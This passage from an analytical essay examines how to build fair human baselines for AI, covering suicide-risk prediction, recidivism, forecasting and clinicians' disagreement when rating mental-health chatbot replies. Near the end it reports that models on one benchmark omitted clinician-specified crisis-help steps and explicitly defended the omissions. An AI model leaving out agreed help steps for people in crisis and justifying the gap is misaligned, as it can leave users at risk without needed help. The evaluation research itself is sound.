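| High risk, did not self-harm | 700 | 850 |
| Low risk, self-harmed | 900 | 900 |
| Low risk, did not self-harm | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Sensitivity | 25% | 14% |
| PPV | 30% | 15% |

The clinicians' ratings are the same in both columns, but their advantage over random flagging falls from 17 points to 5. If the care removed two-thirds of the risk, 10% of each group would self-harm. The ratings would then look no better than random flags, even though acting on them had prevented 200 cases of self-harm. If the care worked even better, the clinicians would seem worse than chance.

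How much this changes real scores depends on how well the care works. In the earlier example based on pooled error rates, clinicians had a sensitivity of 31%. Suppose that every patient they flagged received extra care and nobody else did. If the care prevented 17% of repeat self-harm, the effect that Ross and colleagues assumed for safety plans and phone calls on suicide attempts, the clinicians' true sensitivity would be 35%. If it prevented 53%, the figure they assumed for CBT, the true sensitivity would be 49%, so the clinicians would still have missed about half of the patients who would have repeated self-harm without extra care. The PPV would change more, from 28% to 34% in the first case and 60% in the second.

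Treatment can therefore account for a very low score only if it is very effective. Nock and colleagues note that clinicians who rated a patient as high risk often recommended admission, which may have prevented some attempts. But they think the resulting bias may be slight, because evidence suggests that admission may do little to prevent suicide.

Past treatment also affects the AI's score, sometimes in its favour. A model trained on old records learns patients' risk under the care they received, which *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls the risk "under current care". The paper gives the example of a model that predicted which hospital patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk because hospitals had often treated them intensively, and they had done well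 as a result. Sending them home would probably have made their outcomes worse than the model predicted. On past records, however, the model would have scored better than a doctor who considered these patients to be in particular danger, although the doctor's view was safer to act on.

The problem also affects predictions over many years, because patients may start treatment later. QRISK3, a British tool that predicts heart attacks and strokes over 10 years, ignores whether the patients in its data later took statins. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) explains that ignoring an effective later treatment makes the predicted risk lower than the risk the patient would face untreated.

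Looking only at untreated patients does not usually solve this. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model from New Zealand that gives a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medication to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. The difference probably comes from earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, rather than from the medication those episodes led doctors to prescribe. Similarly, clinicians may have been least worried about the high-risk psychiatric patients who received no extra care, so those patients' outcomes would understate the risk in the whole group.

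Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, conclude that evaluations without data on interventions either measure nothing meaningful, depend on strong assumptions or show only the best a model could achieve. This is a good argument for trials that compare outcomes with and without an AI, because such trials do not need to establish which individual warnings were correct.

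### Outcomes seen only for some people

Suicide researchers can usually find out what happened to a patient, even if treatment changed the outcome. But when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives another example from child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only for the cases an agency chose to investigate.

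Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes how it changes what a model estimates. Let Y = 1 mean that a person reoffends, X be the recorded facts and D = 1 mean that the judge releases the person. A court wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that someone with these facts would reoffend. The data show only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among people with these facts whom a judge released.

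Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. A judge notices something about 500 of them that the record leaves out, and detains them. Half of those 500 would have reoffended, compared with 10% of the 500 whom the judge releases. A model trained only on the outcomes of the released defendants would put the risk at 10% for everyone with this record, when the true risk across all 1,000 is 30%. A court that followed the model might release them all.

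The judge's score is even more misleading. All 50 recorded offences count as misses, while the 250 offences that detention prevented are not recorded, so the judge's sensitivity appears to be zero when it is 83%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with this harder case, in which the human decision-maker sees information that the algorithm lacks. Without further assumptions, its method can only narrow the range of possible answers.

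Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, solved part of the problem using bail decisions in New York City. Some judges release more defendants than others, and cases reach them more or less at random. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was known. They then had an algorithm choose which of these people to detain, until the share left free matched a stricter judge's release rate. Because the algorithm only added detentions, everyone it left free had actually been released, so the researchers could count their crimes instead of guessing.

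"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", a study of bail decisions, included a simulation suggesting that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. This is strong evidence that the judges often misjudged risk, though judges may also have aims that crime counts don't measure.

A similar study may be possible in psychiatry. Some psychiatrists admit patients more readily than others, and the duty rota often determines which one a patient sees. Researchers could start with the patients whom the less cautious psychiatrists sent home, and test whether an AI would have made better choices about which of them to admit.

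### Attempts that records miss

Many studies identify suicide attempts from diagnostic codes in hospital records. These codes miss many attempts, and the share they miss varies substantially between settings, according to *Suicide attempt risk in autism*, a study of 2.3 million people's health records. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* notes that the codes also give little information about intent, so it includes injuries of undetermined intent to avoid undercounting.

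*Multi-site medical record review for validation of intentional self-harm coding* checked coded emergency visits in three US states against the medical notes. This kind of check can show how often a code is right, but not how many cases were left uncoded. Some coded cases in Colorado involved self-harm that was not recent at the time of the visit.

The effect on the human score depends on which cases are missing. In the 10,000-patient example, suppose the codes identify only half of the 1,600 return visits for self-harm, regardless of how clinicians rated the patient. The clinicians' sensitivity stays at 31%, but their PPV falls from 28% to 14%. Now suppose staff look more carefully at patients rated high risk, so the codes capture 80% of the return visits among those patients and 40% among the rest. The clinicians' sensitivity appears to rise to 47%, because the data omit a larger share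 of the return visits they missed than of those they predicted.

An AI trained on the codes has an advantage because it can learn which patients are likely to receive one. A clinician who correctly predicts an attempt gets no credit if nobody codes it. A narrow AI lead on coded outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the AI predicts attempts better than clinicians do.

### Fair conditions for people and machines

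A low score can also reflect the conditions of the test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from the study of language and child development between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They may know that objects fall but have poor control of their hands.

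Firestone gives an example in which people and machines looked more different than they were because only the machines' answers were restricted. Image-recognition systems confidently labelled some abstract patterns as everyday objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The systems had to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas people could describe the patterns freely. When people also had to choose from a short list, they picked the machine's label more often than they would have by chance.

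A study that reduces clinicians' opinions to a yes or a no can greatly understate how well they rank patients. Clinicians in five English hospitals rated patients on a ten-point scale, and their ratings had an AUC of 0.74. If a clinician with that AUC could only flag patients, and did so at a specificity of 90%, the sensitivity would be about 36% and the AUC calculated from the flags would be only 0.63. (This assumes that the clinician's underlying estimates are normally distributed, with the same spread among patients with and without the outcome.) On the same assumption, the pooled sensitivity of 31% and specificity of 85% suggest that clinicians could rank patients with an AUC of about 0.65, rather than the 0.58 calculated from the flags.

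Firestone recommends giving machines the limits people have, giving people the limits machines have, or adapting the task to each. The right choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. To learn whether clinicians weigh evidence well, researchers should give the clinician and the model the same facts. To decide which method a hospital should use, they should give each what it would have in practice, even if the clinician meets the patient and the model reads ten years of records.

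*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises researchers to give people and algorithms matching cases, try out the test first, and avoid tiring people or relying on their memory unless fatigue or memory is what they want to study. Researchers should also report how much people's scores varied and the participant details requested in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. These details are often missing. One study that reported better-than-human image recognition had tested a single person. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

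Human scores also depend on motivation. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve a set of visual puzzles, warns that its average score describes online workers at a particular rate of pay. Different pay, more time pressure or a broader sample could change it. The same caution applies when clinicians fill in a risk form mainly to protect themselves legally, as they did at the Australian health service.

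Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that the link between a psychological test's answers and the trait it measures may not hold for an AI, because the test's developers established that link by studying people. They ask for evidence of measurement invariance, which means that people and AI systems with the same level of the trait would have the same distribution of scores. Without invariance, similar scores can be a coincidence. On some personality tests, for example, giving the same answer to every question produces a score near the human average, because half of the questions are scored in reverse.

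This objection is weak for prediction tasks, because a correct forecast of self-harm is correct whoever makes it, but it is much stronger for written exams. People who know the material have usually practised with patients, so a clinician who passes an exam on suicide prevention can probably also notice when a patient is avoiding a question, while an AI with the same mark may not be able to.

### Predicting who will reoffend

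Better measurement can't help if the outcome is unpredictable. Research on criminal reoffending shows how hard it is to recognise that situation.

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compares people with COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The study recruited 400 people online, with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. Their predictions were correct about 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula using two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

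When untrained people, a tiny formula and elaborate software all score about the same, one might suspect that nobody can do much better. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested this by changing the conditions of the original study, which had told participants after each answer whether they were right, given them only five facts about each defendant, and used a group in which nearly half reoffended. The researchers collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people across four datasets. Participants gave probabilities on a 30-point scale, and the researchers restricted the algorithms to the same scale.

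| Share of correct predictions | People, told the results | People, not told | COMPAS | Researchers' own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| New arrest for violence (base rate 11%) | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

The first row reproduces the original finding. In the second, people did much worse than the algorithms, mainly because they overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had told them the base rate. But the algorithms' 89% accuracy only matches what someone would get by predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence.

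How well each method ranked people is more informative. In one set of data, 9% of people on probation went back to prison. Lin and colleagues gave participants descriptions based on ten additional risk factors, such as employment and substance use, but did not tell them the results. The half that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who went back to prison, compared with 50% expected in a random half. The figure was 74% for an established risk tool and 80% for the researchers' model.

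People and models ranked defendants about equally well when they had only a few facts. More facts improved the models' rankings but hardly changed people's. So the similar scores in the original study partly reflected how little information everyone had, and did not show that reoffending couldn't be predicted better.

The study also suggests that some human errors would be easy to fix. People who were told the results learned to predict reoffending less often, which raised their accuracy from 60% to 83% for violent crime. Judges rarely get such feedback, and clinicians often don't learn what happened to patients who went elsewhere. However, Lin and colleagues expect feedback to help less with ranking, so clinicians might learn how many patients to flag but not which ones.

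### Forecasting world events

Forecasting tournaments provide a cleaner comparison, because forecasters rarely influence the outcome and everyone can see what it was. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on questions about politics, business, technology and other subjects. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

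| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In mid-2025, Metaculus saw no clear trend in the bots' results. A year later, the professionals' lead over the bots had almost disappeared. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the remaining lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

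A statistical tie of this kind does not prove that the teams are equally good. In spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score on the 99 questions the teams shared ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either team could have been somewhat better. The result also depends on which bots are included. In the summer, the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

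In the earlier results, the professionals did better than the bots on the same questions, so the bots' scores were not evidence of a ceiling. The similar scores in 2026 do not show that both teams have reached a ceiling either, since a better forecaster could still beat them. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes this point about another forecasting test. The best human forecasters are a reference point that AI systems may be able to surpass.

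That test has a different weakness. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Clinicians' baselines are often older still. The search behind the pooled sensitivity of 31% ended in January 2016, so the figure cannot reflect later changes in training or practice.

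### Telling a ceiling from a gap

The clinicians in the treatment example correctly sorted every patient into a group with a 30% risk or a group with a 10% risk. Yet even without any treatment, their sensitivity was only 25%. If nothing distinguished patients within each group, no person or machine that flagged 1,000 patients could expect to do better.

Now suppose that a questionnaire divides the 9,000 low-risk patients into 1,000 with a 50% risk and 8,000 with a 5% risk. The total number who will self-harm does not change. A hospital that still flags 1,000 patients can choose the group with a 50% risk, which raises its sensitivity from 25% to 42%. With only the information the clinicians had, 25% was the highest sensitivity it could reach by flagging 1,000 patients.

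A ceiling is therefore easier to disprove than to prove. If a model predicts better than clinicians from the same facts, the clinicians had not reached the limit of what those facts could predict. In the Boston study, models predicted attempts better than clinicians did, using items the clinicians had recorded themselves. If new information improves the predictions, the outcome was more predictable than the old information allowed. In the study by Nock and colleagues, patients' own answers predicted attempts better than health records did.

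Repeated failure by both people and machines is weaker evidence, but it accumulates. Teismann and colleagues cite Franklin and colleagues' finding that prediction of suicide attempts and deaths had not improved in 50 years, despite a huge increase in research. However, that finding concerns single risk factors rather than methods that combine them. The forecasting results are also a reason not to treat a flat trend as permanent. But in forecasting, professionals outperformed the bots, which showed that better predictions were possible. Nobody has yet shown the same for predicting suicide over the next few days.

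More convincing evidence of a ceiling would come from several very different methods given detailed, recent information about the same patients. If they reached the same accuracy, missed the same people and stopped improving when researchers added new kinds of data, the remaining errors would probably be unavoidable at the time of prediction. Later assessments might still catch some of them, since a phone call a week later could reveal an argument or job loss that happened after the first prediction.

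Current evidence suggests that clinicians could predict suicide attempts better than they do, so matching them is too easy a test for an AI. It also suggests that even a much better predictor would be wrong about most of the people it flagged as likely to die by suicide within days. The best statistical tool is therefore a sensible baseline for the accuracy of an AI's predictions, but the decision to act on them needs a separate limit.

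### A study that would give a trustworthy baseline

Nock and colleagues met several requirements of a good baseline, because they asked clinicians for numerical probabilities and did not rely only on hospital codes to find attempts. But they studied only one emergency department, and treatment and incomplete follow-up may have distorted the results.

A stronger study would enrol every eligible patient at several hospitals, including those who seem to be at low risk. Before seeing any AI score, the clinician would estimate each patient's chance of attempting suicide within a stated period, once assuming usual care and once assuming usual care plus a specified form of extra care. The clinician would separately say whether to offer the extra care. Researchers could then judge the ranking, the probabilities and the decision without guessing what "medium risk" meant. The AI would make its predictions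 at the same moment and for the same period.

A hospital without enough places for everyone could account for the effect of treatment by using a lottery to allocate them. In the treatment example, suppose 500 of the 1,000 high-risk patients get extra care this way. About 75 of them would self-harm, compared with about 150 of the 500 without it. The results for the patients without extra care would give the true PPV of 30%. Doubling their 150 cases to represent the whole high-risk group, and adding the 900 cases in the low-risk group, would give the true sensitivity of 25%. Comparing the patients with and without extra care would also show whether the care works. The lottery would be acceptable only if the hospital could not treat everyone and had no good reason to put particular patients first, and patients in urgent danger would have to be exempt.

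Researchers who don't know the ratings would then look for attempts in interviews, records from other hospitals and death registers. They would report results for each clinician as well as the average, and have a second clinician independently assess some of the patients. Clinicians should make some assessments on ordinary shifts, to measure the performance an AI would replace, and others with plenty of time, to get closer to what they are capable of. Giving half the clinicians regular feedback would show how much of the gap training could close.

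Such a study would need roughly 330 patients with the outcome to estimate a sensitivity of about 31% to within 5 percentage points. For repeat self-harm within a year of hospital treatment, finding that many would take about 2,100 patients in total, and more if a lottery withholds part of the data or if each clinician assesses many patients. For suicide within a year of psychiatric discharge, it would take about 66,000, so a trustworthy baseline for deaths would probably require many hospitals to collect predictions in the same way for years.

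## Tasks where experts disagree about the right answer

Even a flawless study of predictions would help little in judging a chatbot's reply to someone who is suicidal, because clinicians usually decide which answers count as correct. If they disagree with one another, it is unclear what a high score means.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues measured how much experts agree about AI replies. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten kinds of risk such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, and had four AI models reply to each one. Three psychiatrists practised with the scoring guide together for 90 minutes. Each then rated all 360 replies alone on eight five-point scales, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written them.

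The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than differences between raters or error. The ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales. Values below 0.40 are usually considered poor.

Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledges the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this scale, while another gave the same replies 3s, 4s and 5s. If the pass mark were 3, the first would fail at least 92% of the replies and the second would pass essentially all of them.

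Interviews afterwards suggested that neither had misread the guide. The stricter psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or what help is available. The more lenient one, who always asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The third cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat and not try again.

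Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are incompatible clinical philosophies, which more training would not reconcile. This is plausible for boundaries, where the pattern is so regular. But the researchers used only three raters, whom they chose for their different backgrounds. With one psychiatrist for each philosophy, it is hard to tell a school of thought from a personal habit. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study can't show how often a psychiatrist would disagree with their own earlier rating.

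The ICC may also exaggerate the disagreement. If all the replies are of similar quality, even small differences between raters produce a low ICC. For replies about suicidal thoughts, the average deviation between raters was 0.60 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. (The paper's summary says suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but its own figures put replies about hallucinations marginally higher.)

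The harm ratings are harder to interpret because the paper first describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats a high harm score as more harmful. The psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries gave average ratings above 4.7 on both harm scales, which could mean that this psychiatrist considered the replies either almost harmless or very dangerous.

### What a score can mean when experts disagree

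Adding raters makes an average more stable. If one rater's ICC is r, the average of n raters has a reliability of:

n × r ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With the study's pooled ICC of 0.27, averaging the ratings of nine psychiatrists would be enough to reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers call excellent. Ratings of boundaries would need 32 psychiatrists. But a stable average may not be a good answer. The strict psychiatrist's mean score for boundaries was 2.1 and the lenient one's was 3.8, and the midpoint of about 3 matches neither one's view of what a chatbot should do.

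Disagreement also limits how high a system can score. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rating replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since two clinicians who each approved 70% of replies at random would agree on 58% of them.

Suppose any two clinicians agree on 75% of replies, and three clinicians create an answer key by majority vote. The best possible score then depends on how the disagreement is spread.

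| | Every reply equally disputed | Half unanimous, half evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians agree | 75% | 75% |
| Another clinician's expected score against the key | 81% | 75% |
| Expected score of an AI that always gives the profession's majority view | 94% | 75% |

When every reply is equally disputed, about 85% of clinicians share the majority view of each one. A panel of three will sometimes include at least two dissenters, so about 6% of the answers in the key will go against the majority opinion among clinicians. An AI that always gave the majority view would score 94% and beat the typical clinician by 13 points, but only because its opinions were more typical than the clinician's. When clinicians are evenly split on half the replies, nobody can expect to score more than 75%. A system that reliably did better would have learned the opinions of that particular panel.

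An agreement rate alone doesn't show how high a score can go. Developers would also have to publish the vote counts for each item.

The same caution applies to results in which AI beats experts. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reports that ChatGPT scored about as well as doctoral students in clinical psychology or counsellors with master's degrees. Claude scored better than people who had just finished training in suicide intervention, and better than psychiatrists in other studies. If the correct answers on such a test are the average opinions of an expert panel, a model can beat individual experts by being closer to the average.

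OpenAI also reports how often GPT-5's replies comply with the company's own written description of good and bad behaviour. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an update raised compliance from 77% to 91%, as judged by an automated grader. Disagreement among clinicians doesn't cap this score, because a model can follow a written policy perfectly even if half of all clinicians dislike it.

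The share of replies that broke the policy fell from 23% to 9%, a large improvement by OpenAI's standard. Clinicians also found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The report gives no score for a human counsellor on the same conversations.

### How a rubric settles a dispute

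Clinicians agree much more in some studies than in others. The measures in this table differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | What clinicians judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Single replies, on broad five-point scales | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| OpenAI | Whether a reply was desirable | 71% to 77% |
| Bentley and colleagues (VERA-MH) | Whole conversations, using 30 specific items | 0.77, where 0 is chance |

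The higher agreement in the VERA-MH validation study probably came partly from its detailed rating form and partly from its choice of raters. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which also employed the researchers, and they received training before the study and feedback during it. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have inflated the agreement.

Even so, the three clinicians who rated each conversation were unanimous on only 75% of the ratings. In 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one called the chatbot's behaviour best practice and the other said it had a high potential for harm. The scoring rules partly explain these splits, because the most serious problem a clinician notices determines the whole rating. Two clinicians who differ on one detail can therefore end up at opposite ends of the scale.

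An AI judge using the same form agreed with the clinicians' majority slightly better (0.81) than the clinicians agreed with one another. However, good overall agreement can hide errors on the cases that matter most. The four models the researchers tried as judges missed between 15% and 23% of what the majority rated as potentially very harmful.

Raters can also agree because a detailed rubric has already settled the question that experts dispute. VERA-MH marks a chatbot down if it fails to tell the user that it is an AI. This rule is close to the strict psychiatrist's position in the study by Jafari and colleagues. The lenient psychiatrist could think the rule is wrong and still apply it accurately, so high agreement shows that raters understand the rule in the same way but doesn't show that they endorse it.

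*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, is another example. The researchers tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's side of each conversation, and each has its own list of criteria for a good reply. An AI model drafted most of the lists from clinicians' notes, and clinicians then reworded nearly nine in ten of the model's criteria and added many of their own.

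The model that drafted the criteria worked from a fixed set of topics, so every list includes a criterion about safety disclaimers. The typical model met only 8% of these criteria. Clinicians hardly agreed on whether a reply had met them (0.27, where 0 is chance), compared with 0.64 across all criteria. Rein and colleagues say that disclaimers appear throughout the benchmark because of how they built it, and that this is not a clinical finding. Someone who thinks disclaimers are unnecessary could reasonably ignore the low score on these criteria.

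In the same study, agreement depended heavily on what the clinicians were asked. It fell to 0.03 when they labelled the safety of each turn in a conversation instead of checking the final reply against the list. Rein and colleagues had hoped to use those labels to test whether models get worse as a conversation goes on, but they withdrew the analysis.

### Tests that include people

Few researchers who test chatbots' replies give people the same task. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) did so in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, using ten short messages, two for each of five symptoms, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. A psychiatrist on the team set a yes-or-no rule for judging replies to each message. For example, an appropriate reply to a user who believed they were dead had to say that they were probably alive.

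Sixteen licensed US therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, all since overtaken by newer models, scored below 80%, and a group of commercial therapy chatbots scored about 50%.

This is useful evidence that the models of the time did worse than therapists, but it is only a rough human baseline. Each therapist saw half the messages, so the 93% comes from about 80 answers. If those answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 85% to 97%. One researcher graded the therapists' answers by hand, while GPT-4o graded the models' answers. The rules are also less clear-cut than they look, because a therapist might reasonably ask about a delusion before contradicting it.

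*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to 90 questions posted on a public forum. Each question had one answer from a licensed therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. 150 ordinary users and 23 therapists rated the answers without being told that AI had written some of them. Both groups rated the AI answers higher for clarity, support and respect. The therapists also found the AI answers more professionally acceptable.

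Yet 76% of the users said they would rather get help from a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists were extremely unlikely to recommend AI for the kind of advice a therapy session provides. These preferences don't necessarily contradict the ratings, because someone can like a written answer and still want a person who will remember them next week and take responsibility for mistakes.

We can learn little about crises from Wang and colleagues' results. The questions covered more than 30 topics, including relationships, and the researchers checked that no answer contained harmful material, so the study can't show how often a model produces dangerous answers. A forum post is also a weak example of a therapist's work, because the therapist can't ask questions before answering. The AI answers were longer too, which may have made them seem more thorough.

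The two studies reached opposite results partly because they measured different things. Moore and colleagues checked whether an answer avoided a specific mistake, while Wang and colleagues asked whether people liked it. A chatbot could do well on one test and badly on the other.

### How people respond in practice

Therapists who write answers for a study may be more careful than they are at work. Researchers have to observe ordinary practice to learn what a user would get from a person. Two teams did this in 2007. Mishara and colleagues monitored calls to crisis lines, and Feldman and colleagues studied doctors who saw actors posing as patients.

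Actors who play patients are especially useful for comparing doctors with AI. They can tell every doctor the same story, so researchers know what each doctor had the chance to notice. A chatbot could receive the same story in writing, and clinicians could then judge transcripts from both without knowing which was which. The comparison would be imperfect, because a doctor can see the patient's face and has only a few minutes, but it would show how often doctors under normal pressure ask about suicide.

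Crisis-line workers are a closer match for a chatbot, since they can't see the caller either. *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk* reports that these workers often depend on callers saying outright that they are suicidal. But people close to an attempt may be less able to recognise and describe what they feel. A test in which the user states the danger plainly would therefore be too easy for both workers and chatbots.

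In *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, workers described shifts averaging about seven calls. Suicide came up in 56.5% of the calls, and the danger was imminent in 1%. The 56.5% figure is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the other callers were suicidal or whether the worker should have asked them. An AI that raised the subject in 57% of conversations would match the workers' figure but could be asking the wrong people.

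### What the newest chatbot results leave out

On DistressBench, the best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Models were good at avoiding harmful content and moralising. They did much worse at calming the situation, where the median was 46%.

In 35.3% of conversations in which a model had clearly recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians had specified for getting the user help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help. The other 5.5% offered none, which amounts to about 2% of all the crises that models recognised.

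Both figures are accurate, but a developer could use one to report that its models almost always direct people to help, while a critic could use the other to report that they often leave out steps clinicians consider important. Whether the missing steps matter depends on the criteria, which the models often did not favour. When the researchers showed a model a reply that met a criterion it had missed, without revealing the criterion, it usually still preferred its own reply. In 39% of the cases about getting help, the model's explanation included an explicit defence of the omission. Rein and colleagues treat which side is right as a clinical question that cannot be settled with their test.

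DistressBench includes a clinician score of 98.7%, but Rein and colleagues say it is not a human baseline. The clinicians could see the criteria when they produced their answers, and most of the answers began as AI drafts. The score shows that it is possible to meet nearly all the criteria. A counsellor typing in real time would probably score much lower, partly because longer replies tend to meet more criteria. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, and adjusting for length would move the model from first place to seventh.

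*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of real conversations, also lacks a human comparison. It covered 20,000 conversations with Ash, the chatbot whose results Insel cites. Four of the six researchers, including Stamatis, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The team counted a conversation as a failure if it contained a risk of suicide or self-harm and the user got no crisis resources, a criterion that resembles the duty to refer in recent chatbot laws. All three failures they found involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

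The second half of the audit was less thorough. For the first 10,000 conversations, clinicians reviewed any that Ash's own classifier had missed and an AI judge had flagged in at least one of four runs. For the other 10,000, the judge had to flag a conversation in at least three runs. So clinicians reviewed 276 conversations from the first batch and 68 from the second, and all three failures came from the first. The absence of failures in the second batch is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

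One of the three also shows how a simple rule, such as requiring a crisis number, can misjudge a conversation. Ash didn't give one, but the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation.

| Evaluation | What counted as correct | Did people do the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | A psychiatrist's rule for each message | Yes, 16 therapists |
| Wang and colleagues | Users' and therapists' ratings | Yes, therapists on a public forum |
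| OpenAI | The company's written policy | No |
| Bentley and colleagues (VERA-MH) | A rubric, as clinicians applied it | No |
| Rein and colleagues | Clinicians' criteria for each conversation | No, clinicians saw the criteria |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Whether the user got crisis resources | No |

Without a human score, readers can't tell whether the typical model's 71% on DistressBench is better or worse than an ordinary counsellor's score. To interpret a human score, researchers would have to ask the counsellors why they left out each step. If experienced counsellors scored 60%, they might have forgotten important steps, or left them out on purpose because a list of services can interrupt someone who has just started to talk.

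People also disagree about how to use a human score. Stamatis and colleagues accept that clinicians miss signs of risk, but say AI should arguably meet a stricter standard because it has no licensing process or similar outside accountability. But one psychiatrist whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed found it difficult to demand an extremely high standard from AI when psychiatrists themselves predict suicide so poorly. The argument about accountability is a good reason for licensing or outside audits of AI.

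### Keeping disagreement in the answer key

Jafari and colleagues recommend that researchers stop averaging ratings from experts who disagree. Raters would state their clinical approach before they begin, and researchers would report results separately for each approach. A developer might then learn that its chatbot sets adequate boundaries in nearly all replies by one standard and in fewer than a tenth by another. Separate results are more informative than a mediocre average because they show the developer exactly which decision it has to make.

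Another option is to record what share of clinicians approve each reply. A system would lose many points for a reply that nine in ten clinicians reject, but few for one that divides them evenly. This requires larger panels than most studies use. If ten clinicians split five to five, the share of all clinicians who approve could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. Researchers could save effort by asking a few clinicians about every reply and a larger group only about the disputed ones.

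Neither method determines what a chatbot should say. A crisis service can choose the approach that suits its callers, but a general chatbot often can't tell whether a user is idly curious or in danger. Jafari and colleagues suggest treating disagreement as a warning, so that the system acts more cautiously or brings in a person. But experts also disagree about what caution requires. One psychiatrist might want an immediate referral, while another might fear that it would end the conversation.

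### Scoring only clear failures

A test can avoid many disputes by counting as failures only the replies that almost every clinician would condemn. Experts also agree much more easily on narrow questions. In the audit of Ash, two psychologists working independently were asked only whether there was a risk and whether the user got crisis resources, and they agreed on 97% of the conversations they reviewed. This kind of test also suits a fixed limit on harm, because a regulator can ban specific behaviour without deciding what the ideal reply would be.

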